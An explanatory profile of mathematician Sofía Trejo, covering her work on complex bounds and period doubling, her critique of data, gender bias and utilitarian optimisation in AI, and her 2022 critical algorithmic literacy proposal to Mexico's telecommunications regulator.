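# Sofía Trejo: from mathematics to AI ethics at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

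## Education, research posts and the move to AI ethics

Sofía Trejo is a Mexican mathematician who works on the ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She earned her doctorate in dynamical systems, the mathematical study of how systems change over time, and had moved to AI by 2020. She later joined the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre. Her public work since moving to AI is based on three ideas: that data give only a partial picture of reality, that people have a right to the knowledge they need to judge the algorithms in their lives, and that designers who work with a technology's future users may decide not to build it.

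### Warwick, São Paulo and London

Trejo studied mathematics at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and then went to the University of Warwick in England on a government scholarship, as she recounts in *Sofia Trejo*, her teacher profile for the International Mathematics Master's. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Sofia Trejo* lists a 2014 doctorate with the thesis *Complex bounds for interval maps*, supervised by Sebastian van Strien. She had lectured on the subject at a workshop in Rio de Janeiro in 2013.

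Trejo next held a postdoctoral scholarship under Edson de Faria at the University of São Paulo. *Low dimensional multimodal maps*, a grant record of the São Paulo state research foundation (FAPESP), gives her full name as Sofía Trejo Abad and dates the scholarship from 1 November 2014 to 17 October 2016. Artur Avila and Mikhail Lyubich had shown that, for maps whose graph has a single hump, repeated magnification draws related maps together at an exponential rate. Trejo proposed to extend this result to graphs with several humps, and to deduce that a certain intricate type of map is so rare that a typical family contains almost none. Proving a well-known conjecture of Jacob Palis on the long-run behaviour of typical systems required this deduction in the several-hump case.

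The biographies that mention Trejo's post at Imperial College London don't date it. She lists São Paulo before London in her own account, and her doctorate and the start of her Brazilian scholarship both fall in 2014, so the London post most likely came after October 2016. Van Strien, her former supervisor, works at Imperial, so the move would have reunited them.

### Period doubling

Both of Trejo's mathematics papers are about what happens when the same rule is applied to a number, then to each result in turn. The standard example is the logistic map, x → rx(1−x), where x lies between 0 and 1 and r between 0 and 4. The value x might represent a population as a share of the largest its habitat could hold, while r sets the rate of growth.

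For r between 1 and 3, the sequence settles on the single value 1−1/r. This resting point attracts nearby values only while the slope of the map there, 2−r, stays between −1 and 1. The slope reaches −1 at r = 3. Beyond that, the sequence overshoots the resting point every time and falls into a cycle of two values. At r = 3.2, it alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. The two-cycle stops attracting nearby values in the same way when the product of the slopes at its two points, 4 + 2r − r², drops to −1 at r = 1 + √6. A cycle of four then replaces it. At r = 3.5, the sequence repeats the values 0.383, 0.827, 0.501 and 0.875.

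| r at which the cycle doubles | Length of the new cycle | Gap from the previous value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0000 | 2 | |
| 3.4495 | 4 | 0.4495 |
| 3.5441 | 8 | 0.0946 |
| 3.5644 | 16 | 0.0203 |
| 3.5688 | 32 | 0.0044 |

The doublings accumulate at r ≈ 3.5699, and chaos begins above that value. Each gap between doublings is four to five times as long as the next, and the ratio approaches about 4.669. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum, and independently Pierre Coullet and Charles Tresser, discovered that the limiting ratio is the same for any family of one-hump maps if the top of the hump is shaped like a parabola. Clark, van Strien and Trejo (2016) describe this discovery in *Complex bounds for real maps* for the family x² + λ, which is the logistic map in other coordinates.

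Feigenbaum, Coullet and Tresser proposed an explanation called renormalisation. At the value where the doublings accumulate, two steps of the map carry a small interval around the top of the hump into itself, and the graph of those two steps, once magnified, is again a single hump. One can repeat the operation inside the smaller hump indefinitely. If the magnified graphs converge to one fixed shape whatever the starting formula, the scaling ratios must agree too. Convergence is difficult to prove because a graph could in principle become more distorted with each magnification.

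### What "Complex bounds for real maps" proves

Dennis Sullivan found a way around this difficulty about 35 years ago by letting x be a complex number, so that the map acts on a plane instead of a line. A magnified piece of the map then extends to a map from a disc U onto a larger disc V that contains U. A *complex bound* is a minimum thickness for the ring between U and V that holds at every level of magnification. With such a bound, classical theorems limit how much the map can distort shapes, and the magnified maps cannot degenerate.

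Trejo's supervisors, van Strien in Warwick and de Faria in São Paulo, have both written on this subject. Van Strien and Welington de Melo wrote the textbook whose last chapter gives a full exposition of Sullivan's theory. In their survey *Dennis Sullivan's Work on Dynamics* (2023), de Faria and van Strien call that chapter arguably the only place where the theory appeared with full details.

Sullivan's proof covered certain maps with one hump. Later authors extended it, mostly to maps whose critical points, the points where the slope is zero, all have even order. The order of a critical point is the power that the map resembles near it. An even order gives a peak or a trough, as with x², and an odd order gives a flat spot where the graph keeps rising or falling, as with x³. Clark, van Strien and Trejo proved complex bounds for critical points of any integer order, even or odd, whether or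 not the map can be magnified forever. Their theorem covers maps given by convergent power series and also maps with only three continuous derivatives. The latter do not extend to the complex plane in the strict sense, so the proof uses extensions that are nearly complex-differentiable close to the real line.

The theorem deals with the hard case, called persistent recurrence, in which a critical point keeps returning near itself in a way that never lets one pass easily to a large scale. In outline, the proof starts with a shrinking sequence of intervals around the critical point. It takes a region around an interval, bounded by two circular arcs, and traces it backwards through the map, step by step, along the path by which points return. Every backward step can make the region bulge a little more, and the number of steps has no limit. The proof therefore uses intervals chosen to keep the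 path under tight control, and shows that the total bulge stays within a fixed amount. Once the intervals are small enough, the resulting bound depends only on the number of critical points and their orders.

The result was new even for real polynomials when some critical points had odd order. It implies that the Julia set of any real polynomial whose critical points are all real is locally connected. (The Julia set is the set of complex starting values at which the long-run behaviour is unstable.) The paper also extends a rigidity theorem to polynomials with critical points of odd order. If two such polynomials have matching patterns of orbits on the real line, then a change of coordinates with limited distortion matches them on the whole complex plane, given a few conditions on the critical points and on borderline cycles. Rigidity of this kind is a main ingredient in proofs that one can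 approximate any map by maps whose critical points all end up near stable cycles.

Other mathematicians also value this kind of result. Levin (2026), in *A simple proof of Sullivan’s complex bounds*, writes that "it is usually a big deal to obtain complex bounds" and that the existing proofs are very technical. He gives a short argument, worked out in detail for maps covered by Sullivan's original theorem, which shows that specialists still thought the first case worth a new proof. Clark and colleagues point out that such bounds fail for some quadratic maps with complex coefficients. Their 119-page paper appeared in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in September 2017.

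### The border between order and chaos

Trejo's author page on the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists one other paper, which she wrote with Trevor Clark on a problem van Strien suggested. MaRDI dates the paper to May 2021, but it appeared in the 2020 volume of the *Proceedings of the London Mathematical Society* (volume 121), and the preprint had been circulating since March 2019.

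The subject is the border of chaos, which the logistic map crosses at r ≈ 3.5699. Mathematicians measure chaos by topological entropy, the rate at which the number of distinguishable orbits grows with time. This number grows exponentially when entropy is positive and more slowly when it is zero. With one parameter, the border is a single point. A map with several humps has several parameters, and the set of all smooth maps of that type has infinitely many, so the border becomes a kind of wall in a very large space. A conjecture from the 1980s held that maps can still cross it only through a cascade of period doublings.

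In *The boundary of chaos for interval mappings*, Clark and Trejo (2019) study interval maps that have cycles of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on through all the powers of two, and no others. These maps have zero entropy. The paper proves that they lie on the boundary of chaos, meaning that one arbitrarily small change can make such a map chaotic and another can leave it with only finitely many cycle lengths. Both changes preserve the number and order of the critical points. The proof covers maps given by power series and maps with at least three continuous derivatives, as long as all critical points have even order.

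Others had settled the conjecture for maps that are merely continuous or have one continuous derivative. Such maps can be altered locally because there is so little smoothness to preserve, but that approach does not seem to work for smoother maps. Daniel Smania had proved a case for smooth maps with several humps, but only where the map looked like a parabola near every critical point and all the critical points shared the same long-run behaviour. Clark and Trejo removed both conditions. They began with a toy model, zigzag graphs with the tips cut off flat, for which Jun Hu and Tresser had already proved the statement. They then extended it to polynomials and finally to general maps, using the complex bounds from their earlier paper for the last stage.

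They also described the shape of the border. It breaks up into cells, and for sufficiently smooth maps each connected part is locally connected, meaning that it does not split into endless separate sheets near any of its points. The corresponding border for circle maps with two turning points has a comb-like structure and is not locally connected. Clark and Trejo left the speed at which magnified maps converge to future work, though the exponential rate had been central to her São Paulo plan. Neither paper's main theorems include the rarity result she had hoped to prove in São Paulo.

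In her profile for the mathematics programme, Trejo says that in mathematics she is most interested in fractals, such as the Mandelbrot set, and the link between renormalisation and the shape of spaces of functions. The second interest fairly describes her paper with Clark.

### From mathematics to AI

Trejo's change of field has no exact date. Her 2019 paper with Clark gives UNAM as her address, and in her International Mathematics Master's profile she calls herself a lecturer in mathematics in Mexico. By the autumn of 2020 she was working in the artificial intelligence alliance of CONACYT, Mexico's national science council, which had also funded her mathematics, according to Víctor Hugo Ábrego's interview with her, *Contra la ética utilitaria en la ciencia de datos* (2020), in *Clavigero*, a magazine of the university ITESO in Guadalajara. Ábrego says she had been studying AI for the last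 few years, so she probably began the new work while her second mathematics paper was awaiting publication. He also gives her name as Sofía Trejo Abad and mentions two postdoctoral posts in mathematics, which confirms that she is the same person.

Neither the interview nor the profile includes a reason for Trejo's move to AI ethics. She told Ábrego that she next wanted to study how AI systems affect questions of gender. Much of their conversation was about training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system derives its rules for classifying or predicting. She does not describe her critique of data as coming from her work in mathematics.

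Trejo also taught AI ethics to undergraduates and postgraduates at UNAM and the Autonomous Technological Institute of Mexico (ITAM), according to IPIE's *Dr. Sofía Trejo*, the fullest of her biographies. The A+ Alliance's *Sofía Trejo*, a directory entry from a coalition that promotes feminist approaches to AI, adds that she designed such courses, taught some of them outside universities, and worked to bring ethics into AI degree curricula. Neither text gives dates for this work. In 2021 and 2022 she sat on the Advisory Council of the Federal Institute of Telecommunications, Mexico's telecommunications regulator.

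### At the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

Trejo was at BSC by 20 April 2023, when she gave a seminar there on a project with interpreters of Indigenous languages that had ended in a decision not to use AI. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *When AI is not the solution* (2023), the announcement of the talk, lists her as a recognised researcher in the High Performance Artificial Intelligence group of the Computer Sciences department. Recognised researcher is the European career stage for people who hold a doctorate but do not yet lead research independently. Ulises Cortés manages the group, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *High Performance Artificial Intelligence*.

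Her host that day, Atia Cortés, works in another department, in the Social Link Analytics unit of Life Sciences. According to her speaker's biography from the CCCB, a Barcelona cultural centre, Cortés is a computer engineer with a doctorate in AI who spent more than a decade on health and assistive technologies before turning to the ethics of AI, and has been a member of the Spanish Bioethics Committee since 2022. Her interests clearly overlap with Trejo's, but hosting a seminar is weak evidence of a working partnership.

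BSC calls the field they share ELSEC, which stands for the ethical, legal, social, economic and cultural aspects of AI. The centre used the term for European values in *El BSC pide la Comisión Europea que fomente mecanismos para valorar los riesgos éticos de la IA*, a statement on European AI policy. It was still recruiting under the label in February 2026, when the reference number of its job advertisement *Trustworthy AI Specialist* included it. IPIE uses ELSEC to describe Trejo's expertise but leaves the law out of its explanation of the term, while her 2023 BSC biography includes the law and adds the environment. These small differences suggest that ELSEC is a loose area of interest rather than a discipline with agreed borders.

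There is little record of what she has produced at the centre. Trejo (2023) is an entry in a Catalan research repository that lists the April seminar as a conference report published by BSC. It has the same abstract as the seminar announcement. The study she presented was about Mexico, and the abstract does not link it to any of the centre's projects.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) staff directory lists her in the same group and at the same rank. Her IPIE profile also lists BSC as her employer. Neither page is dated, so they do not confirm whether she still worked there in late 2026.

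### Affiliations and credits

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is a body of researchers that studies threats to the supply of reliable information. Its profile of Trejo does not describe her role there, but lists organisations she has collaborated with on AI projects: the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which promotes public understanding of AI; Women in AI; Derechos Digitales, which works on digital rights in Latin America; and the University of Montreal. The profile gives no project names or dates, so the extent of each collaboration is unclear. The 2023 seminar announcement also lists her as a member of the Feminist AI Research Network, an international network that supports AI projects built on feminist principles.

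Trejo's biographies differ on her role in the National AI Agenda for Mexico, a 2020 policy document. IPIE calls her research leader for the Agenda's ethics group, while the Barcelona Supercomputing Center calls her a co-leader of the Agenda, which suggests responsibility for the whole. Both descriptions come from short biographies of the kind that speakers usually supply themselves. The narrower title is safer to use because it is more specific, and shortening a biography could more easily turn a group leader into a co-leader of the Agenda than the reverse.

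IPIE also reports that *Forbes México* named her in 2023 as one of the 20 people leading AI in the country. ITAM (2023) congratulated one of its graduates, Diego Halffter, on making the list that October, which confirms that the list existed. ITAM's notice is only about Halffter, so the evidence for Trejo's place on the list is her IPIE biography.

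## Data, gender and the limits of optimisation

In her 2020 interview with Ábrego, whose title means "Against utilitarian ethics in data science", Trejo starts with measurement. Before anyone can train a system, someone has to decide what to record and how, and that decision depends on what they already consider relevant. She mentions gross domestic product, which people use to judge a society's progress by its wealth. Critics who propose a happiness index would look at something else and might rank the same countries differently. She describes data as a limited representation of reality.

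Few people who work with data would dispute that. A thermometer measures only one property of a room but can still measure it correctly, so incompleteness alone is no objection to using data. Trejo's more important point is that a machine-learning system can't check what its data omit, so it imitates them as if they were reality. If its designers define two genders, it will sort everyone into those two, including people who belong to neither. Trejo points to research on the problems such categories cause for trans people, and she calls binary classification a form of systemic violence that has become normal everywhere.

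People's behaviour then becomes new data. A search engine's results limit what people read, which influences how they think and write, and the way they navigate those results becomes data for the next search engine. Users are therefore both a source of data for the technology and part of its workforce. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025), a review of how international AI rules treat gender, describes a harsher version of this loop, in which biased outputs enter new datasets and widen disparities over time. A loop need not widen disparities, but the danger is greatest where a system's decisions determine what data can be collected later. For example, a company that rejects most women never finds out how well those women would have done the job.

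Specialists who share Trejo's concerns differ on how far good design can help. Derechos Digitales' *Feminist reflections for the development of Artificial Intelligence* records a series of conversations from early 2023 in which she took part. In another session, Maia Numerosky, a data science engineer, pointed out that there is less data on informal workers, clandestine abortions, and trans and non-binary people, and that adjusting an algorithm does not improve the database. Fernanda Carles, a programmer, said that a well-designed system can be more objective. Both can be right, because good design helps only with data that has been recorded.

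### How gender returns after deletion

Trejo told Ábrego that most of the gender problems she had studied were connected to language. Her main example was a tool that read CVs and favoured men over equally capable women. Its designers removed the direct references to gender, found that this didn't help, and eventually traced the problem to differences in how men and women write.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied to a company, which hired 240 of the men (30%) and 20 of the women (10%). One word appeared in 60% of the men's CVs and 10% of the women's. The word has nothing to do with ability, and within each sex the company hired applicants who used it at the same rate as those who didn't.

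| Invented example | CVs with the word | CVs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who applied | 480 | 320 |
| Women who applied | 20 | 180 |
| Men hired | 144 | 96 |
| Women hired | 2 | 18 |
| Hiring rate, both sexes | 29.2% | 22.8% |

Even with gender deleted from the records, training will link the word to a higher hiring rate, and the system will score new applicants accordingly. Of the next 100 men and 100 women who apply, 60 men and 10 women will get the higher score.

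Two such words cause more harm than one. If a second word is as frequent as the first in each sex's CVs, and the two appear independently within each sex, the hiring rate is 29.9% for CVs with both words and 18.8% for CVs with neither. With enough such words, the system can separate men from women almost perfectly and its scores approach the original 30% and 10%, so deleting the gender column has almost no effect.

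The cause in this example is the lower hiring rate for women, not the history of mostly male employees that Trejo blames. If the company had hired 30% of the women too, the word would predict nothing, however few women had applied. Adding more women's CVs with the same 10% hiring rate would not help. With 800 women instead of 200, the gap grows, to 27.1% with the word against 16.2% without it. A male majority could be enough by itself in a system that has only the CVs of existing staff and looks for similar ones, which is closer to what Trejo describes. More women's CVs might well help there.

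### Amazon's recruiting tool

Trejo named no company, but her description fits a tool that Amazon had tried to build. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that an Amazon team had been working since 2014 on programs to review job applicants' CVs. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings for software jobs and other technical posts weren't gender-neutral.

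The tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral. According to Dastin, this didn't guarantee that the programs wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and they also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' CVs. These verbs have the same effect as the word in the invented example. Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it couldn't rule out further discrimination, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*.

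The case supports Trejo's main point, that gendered language can carry a bias after designers remove the obvious markers. Her statement that the system learned to recognise gender is less certain, because a program can disadvantage women by rewarding words such as "executed" without working out anyone's sex. Arab News (2018), which carried the same report, also noted that the tool's results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down, so bias was not the only reason it judged talent poorly.

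Her explanation applies only partly to the general language models that an employer might now use to read CVs, because they learn from text at large rather than from one company's hiring record. That text has its own biases. Cupać recalls a 2016 study in which Word2Vec, an early language-processing model trained on Google News articles, completed an analogy as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". But developers also train current models further to change how they respond, which could weaken or reverse a bias, so an employer has to test the particular model. The obvious test, submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, would miss the bias in the invented example, because changing the name leaves the telltale word in place.

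### Job advertisements and the price of attention

Trejo's other case concerns job advertisements, an earlier stage of hiring. Some tools help employers word them more neutrally, which may encourage more women to apply. The employer then pays Facebook or Google, whose systems choose who sees the advertisement. Trejo said that advertisements related to science and technology had been shown to reach men more often than women.

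This matches a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), in which they tested an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics across 190 countries, set to reach men and women equally. Men saw it 20 percent more often than women, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. The gap was worse among younger people starting their careers, according to the Lazaridis Institute's summary of the study.

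Trejo did not explain the gap, and the cause the researchers found does not fit easily with her account of data. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the cause was price, after considering whether the algorithm had learned discrimination from its data or its users. Advertisers value young women highly and pay more to reach them, so a system that gets the most views for its money shows the job advertisement to fewer women. In another invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, and a retailer outbids the employer for one woman in six. The advertisement reaches 1,000 men and about 833 women, or 20% more men than women, even though nobody in the example holds a view about women and science.

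Better data wouldn't close that gap. The employer would have to pay more to reach women, or reserve part of the budget for them where the platform and the law allow. The study therefore offers little support for Trejo's claim that systems copy the biases in their data, but considerable support for her claim about what happens when people leave a social matter to optimisation.

### Optimisation and utilitarianism

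That other claim is that AI systems represent a utilitarian ethics, in which the right action is whichever produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Trejo asks which social problems people want to treat this way, and whether optimisation and automation are suitable answers to any of them. She is partly worried about errors, because statistical systems always make some, and a person can lose a loan or a university place because of a wrong prediction. She also thinks people who turn to AI often make no real effort to find solutions, and instead optimise processes such as discrimination.

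Taken literally, the claim confuses optimisation with utilitarianism. To optimise is to make some quantity as large or as small as possible, and that quantity need not be welfare. Amazon's tool looked for patterns from past hiring, and the advertising systems looked for cheap views. A utilitarian could condemn both results, since turning away able women harms the women and probably the employer. Trejo's own phrase about optimising discrimination weakens her claim, because no utilitarian wants to maximise discrimination.

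Part of Trejo's argument survives, though, because training commonly minimises total or average error, which doesn't depend on who bears the errors. Suppose System A misjudges 5 of 800 men and 45 of 200 women, while System B misjudges 48 of the men and 12 of the women. System A makes 50 errors and System B makes 60, so minimising the total favours System A, even though it misjudges more than one woman in five and System B misjudges 6% of each group. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected to sums of welfare for the same reason, that a good total can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Trejo's argument is much stronger if her real target is this kind of adding up.

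Designers can respond by requiring equal error rates for men and women and letting the system optimise only within that limit, in which case they would choose System B. Moral theories that oppose utilitarianism typically include rules like this, which hold even when breaking them would improve the total, and the mathematics of optimisation allows such rules.

Trejo can answer by drawing on her account of data. Someone has to choose which groups the rule protects, and a rule for men and women doesn't help people the records put in the wrong category. Someone also has to define an error. If a prediction counts as correct when it matches past hiring decisions, equal error rates only mean that the system reproduces those decisions, and the old preference for men in them, equally well for both sexes. A designer could instead require equal shortlisting rates. That would remove the gap at this stage,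 but the system would still choose among the women by how closely they resemble the people the company used to hire.

A rule at one stage of hiring also doesn't correct imbalances from other stages. If 1,200 men and 1,000 women see a job advertisement, and both sexes then apply and reach the shortlist at equal rates, the shortlist still has six men for every five women. This is a good reason for the gender research Trejo was planning, which she hoped would show how such problems accumulate step by step.

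Her argument is weakest on the alternatives. In the invented example, people hired men at three times the rate of women, so leaving the decision with them would preserve the discrimination. A company can at least inspect a scoring rule and change it. Trejo also doesn't explain how to tell which problems suit optimisation. She says that computing needs connections with fields that think differently, but she doesn't name an ethics to replace utilitarianism. Ricaurte Quijano (2025) names one, a feminist ethics of care that puts human rights at the centre of AI governance.

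### Who resists, and who should

In 2020, Trejo thought that journalists and non-governmental organisations had put up the strongest resistance to the indiscriminate use of AI. Academia, she said, often has no incentive to go against itself. Her two cases give this mixed support. A journalist exposed Amazon's tool, but Lambrecht and Tucker, business and economics academics in London and Boston, ran the advertising study. They set out to explain a disparity, though, rather than to resist the technology behind it.

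She nonetheless wanted the change to come from universities, and argued that interdisciplinary training in these fields should be compulsory. She thought the people who build AI tools don't examine the categories they use or how those categories affect people. Cupać attributes part of the problem to the shortage of women in AI, where they make up 22% of the workforce worldwide and hold under 14% of executive positions. Compulsory training could change what builders know, but it would do little to correct this imbalance.

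### Her views after 2020

Trejo's 2022 essay "Entre la técnica y la práctica" ("Between technique and practice") appeared in a volume on feminist AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. She and three co-authors cite it in *When AI is not the solution*, their article on the project with interpreters of Indigenous languages, to support the point that AI's need for data, computing infrastructure and specialist knowledge has left much of its development to the private sector, alone or in collaboration. They add that this concentration produces technology that copies the ideologies and problems of the groups that make it. Trejo had asked in 2020 who chooses what to measure, and the article also raises the question of who has the resources to build AI.

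The article is more hopeful about AI than the 2020 interview, in which Trejo asked whether people want tools that reproduce the problems they hope to solve. The article reports an attempt to make AI that serves liberation. The team decided against building its system, but the article still describes AI's potential for specific problems as real. Because it has four authors, it is only weak evidence that Trejo changed her mind.

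In a January 2023 conversation organised by Derechos Digitales, she spoke about consent. She distinguished between sharing information with each person and sharing it with the world, and said that communities should decide which knowledge becomes public. The earlier interview described users whose searches feed new systems, but didn't mention them having a say. Her last known dated statements on these subjects are from 2023. Her undated IPIE profile lists her focus as gender, the Global South and responsible AI, which suggests continuity, but it doesn't include her opinion of the language models that have spread since.

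## Critical algorithmic literacy in Mexican policy

In June 2022 the Advisory Council of the Federal Institute of Telecommunications (IFT), on which Trejo sat, adopted a proposal on what it called critical algorithmic literacy. In 2020 she had wanted universities to train the people who build AI, and by 2022 she was asking a public body to teach everyone else. The proposal is the clearest case of her ideas reaching a Mexican public authority.

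### The National AI Agenda

The National AI Agenda of 2020, on which Trejo had worked, was a set of proposals for the country written by a coalition called IA2030Mx, not by the government. The coalition had members from universities, companies, civil society and public institutions.

In 2018 the government started on a digital strategy that would include AI, but six years later Mexico still had no national AI strategy, according to UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024). On a 2023 regional index, Mexico scored 8.33 for strategy, against a Latin American average of 35.41. UNESCO advised Mexico to write a strategy with parts on ethics and education, and much of the coalition's task therefore remained undone.

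### A council without power

The Advisory Council was more directly connected to the state. A 2013 constitutional reform created it to advise the IFT, whose board appointed council members from universities, industry and civil society to one-year terms.

The IFT had no obligation to follow their advice. According to the *Propuesta que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones* (2022), every approved text went to all the board's commissioners, who decided whether to discuss it and which part of the institute should receive it. The institute's 11 areas had no common procedure for reviewing these texts. Trejo's Council had trouble finding out what had become of more than 77 recommendations, proposals and opinions issued since 2015.

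Councillors disagreed about how much this mattered, according to the minutes of 23 June 2022, the Consejo Consultivo del IFT's *Séptima Sesión Ordinaria de 2022 del VI Consejo Consultivo* (2022). Luis Miguel Martínez Cervantes, the chair, said it was enough for him that somebody read the recommendations. Ernesto Flores-Roux pointed out that some, such as those on net neutrality, came back years later. Salma Jalife thought some fell outside the work of an infrastructure regulator.

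Jalife's complaint could apply to a proposal on AI literacy. At the same meeting, Trejo said she had added a section on the IFT's legal authority in this area. The section cites the institute's duties to support universal digital inclusion and to train people in telecommunications and broadcasting, but no specific power over AI.

### What the Council recommended

In its *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones* (2022), the IFT's Consejo Consultivo defined critical algorithmic literacy as both a social need and a right. The Council said people in every sector of society should have the knowledge and tools to understand and critically analyse the benefits, risks and possible effects of AI on their lives, society and the environment.

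A footnote explains why the Council preferred this term to "digital literacy". The Council wanted to build on UNESCO's broad idea of literacy, which includes interpreting, creating and communicating in digital settings as well as reading and writing. It wanted to focus on the algorithms involved in AI and on everything that goes into producing them, from mass data collection to the manufacture of devices. It also wanted people to learn critical skills so they could decide how to deal with AI systems and manage their privacy. Here it drew on Critical Theory, a tradition in philosophy and social science that studies how institutions sustain power.

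A digital skills course might teach someone to upload a CV to a job site. Critical algorithmic literacy would also cover what the site does with the CV, whose past decisions trained the software, and what an applicant can do about an unfair result. The Council defines an algorithm as a sequence of well-defined steps that solves a problem. That definition fits long division well but is a poor start for such a lesson, because much of what a machine-learning system does comes from its training data, as Trejo had stressed to Ábrego.

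The Council then proposed eight lines of action, which fall under five purposes.

| Purpose | What the Council asked the IFT to do |
|---|---|
| Teaching materials | Offer courses, talks and materials on critical algorithmic literacy. Cover the sectors that use AI, especially those tied to basic rights such as health, work and education, and teach technical skills alongside ethical and social questions. Explain how people design and deploy AI, and the materials, skills and labour this takes. |
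| Marginalised groups | Fit the content to Mexico's social, economic and political conditions. Make materials for specific groups, including women, LGBT people and Indigenous peoples, on how AI can affect them and amplify discrimination. |
| Surveys | Find out more precisely which groups know what about AI, then design materials around the results. |
| Alliances with schools | Work with the education ministry and with public and private institutions at various levels to spread the courses and materials. |
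| Publicity | Give these resources more space on the IFT's website, include good ones from other organisations, and promote them on social media. |

The plan has two gaps. The Council argued that officials and business leaders need a clear understanding of AI's risks and benefits, but none of the eight lines is aimed at them. It also quoted UNESCO's advice to produce teaching resources in Indigenous languages and noted that knowledge about AI is scarcest outside English, but its own request for materials for Indigenous peoples doesn't mention language. Nor did it name Indigenous peoples among the groups for the new surveys, though that list was open-ended.

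### How many Mexicans had heard of AI

The Council's main evidence of need was a national survey of internet users that the IFT carried out in 2021 and published in May 2022. Of those interviewed, 67.8% had not heard of AI. The national figure was probably higher, because the survey excluded people who did not use the internet. They made up about a quarter of the population aged six and over in 2021, according to estimates that UNESCO cites.

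The IFT conducted the survey before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so that figure is now historical. Asking whether people have heard of AI has since become much less useful.

Interviewers asked people who had heard of AI to name its disadvantages, without offering a list. The most common answer was dependence on technology, at 27.8%, and the replacement of human beings was also among the leading answers. Too few people mentioned discrimination for it to get its own category. When asked which activities collect their data for AI, half named browsing social networks. The Council concluded that people needed to learn more about AI outside social media and online platforms.

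The Council presented these as the views of the people interviewed, but the IFT had asked only the minority who knew of AI. The 27.8% who worried about dependence were therefore about 9% of the full sample. The survey still supports the Council's choice of term, since it suggests that people can know of AI without having considered the harms that most concerned Trejo.

### Trejo's part in the text

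The A+ Alliance attributes the recommendation to Trejo, but the text names no individual author and records a unanimous vote of the Council on 2 June 2022. The minutes of the 5 May meeting, the Consejo Consultivo del IFT's *Quinta Sesión Ordinaria de 2022 del VI Consejo Consultivo* (2022), largely confirm the attribution, since the chair asked Trejo to report on "her recommendation" about digital literacy. She replied that a first draft had circulated in a working group, which would soon meet the IFT staff responsible for the literacy programme and the AI survey. She wanted to add suggestions on areas the institute had not yet covered. Another councillor, Sara Castellanos, urged her to give the IFT credit for what it already did.

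The agenda for 23 June marks the item with Trejo's initials, and other items with those of other councillors. By then the Council had voted, and Trejo reported that she had made all the changes her colleagues requested and added an explanation of the title. That explanation is almost certainly the footnote on why the Council avoided the term "digital literacy", so she probably wrote the clearest account of the idea after the vote.

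Trejo's vote for the text is consistent with her authorship. In the Consejo Consultivo del IFT's *Versión estenográfica de la Quinta Sesión Ordinaria del Consejo Consultivo* (2021), the chair explains that councillors always vote on their own proposals. Trejo therefore led the drafting, with help from a working group whose individual contributions are unknown. The Council as a whole was responsible for the final recommendation.

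### What became of it

The chair sent the recommendation to the IFT's board on 23 June 2022 and asked to be told how the institute handled it. Any reply would have arrived as the Council's term was ending. Eleven of its 14 members returned for the next term, but Trejo did not, according to the membership list in the Consejo Consultivo del IFT's *Informe Anual de Actividades* (2023).

The A+ Alliance wrote that the IFT would implement her recommendation in 2023 as part of a national digital literacy programme. The programme's existence doesn't confirm that the IFT did so, because the programme was launched in 2022, before the Council voted.

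The courses the IFT announced for 2023 do little to support the forecast. The IFT (2023) offered women a summer course in digital skills for entrepreneurs and planned training for people with visual disabilities. In a later release, the IFT (2023) announced free autumn courses to help older adults use smartphones and other digital technology. Teaching particular groups matches the Council's advice, but the IFT was already doing this in 2022. Some of the courses may have touched on AI, but their stated aims are closer to the digital literacy the Council wanted to go beyond.

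Even full adoption would have reached few people. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the programme had about 10,000 beneficiaries across 2022 and 2023. Mexico had 93.1 million internet users in 2022, so the courses reached roughly one in 9,300 of them. The Council's proposed alliances with schools could have made a much larger difference than more IFT courses.

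The IFT (2024) followed with a plan called "El IFT Te Enseña" ("The IFT teaches you"). One part promoted basic internet use and its benefits, and the other promoted skills for the needs that new technologies create. The second part could have included Trejo's idea, but the institute had little time left to develop it. The Senate held hearings on a new telecommunications law in May 2025, and the law passed later that year replaced the IFT, which the Council had advised, with the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission. It is unclear whether the commission kept the courses.

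AI training in Mexico has meanwhile expanded for a different purpose. El Cronista's *El gobierno abrió las inscripciones para estudiar gratis inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that the government opened applications for a free public AI training centre in November 2025. The centre is meant to meet demand for skilled workers, and its partners include Google, Microsoft and Meta. The Council had worried that knowledge of AI was concentrated among its developers. Courses designed with the centre's partners may spread technical skill, but these companies have less reason to teach people when to refuse their products. Trejo's approach is closer to university programmes such as the one described in *Diseño y evaluación de un programa formativo en inteligencia artificial* (2026), which is ethical and humanistic.

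### Would literacy help?

The Council offered no evidence that courses like these change how people use AI or how much they trust it. Its proposed surveys would show which groups knew least, but it did not ask the IFT to test learners before and after a course.

The Council wanted people to weigh benefits against risks, so such a test would need to measure whether a course makes them more willing to rely on an AI system where it is accurate and less willing where it isn't. An overall rise or fall in trust would not show that the course had worked, because people can come to trust or distrust every system without getting better at judging them.

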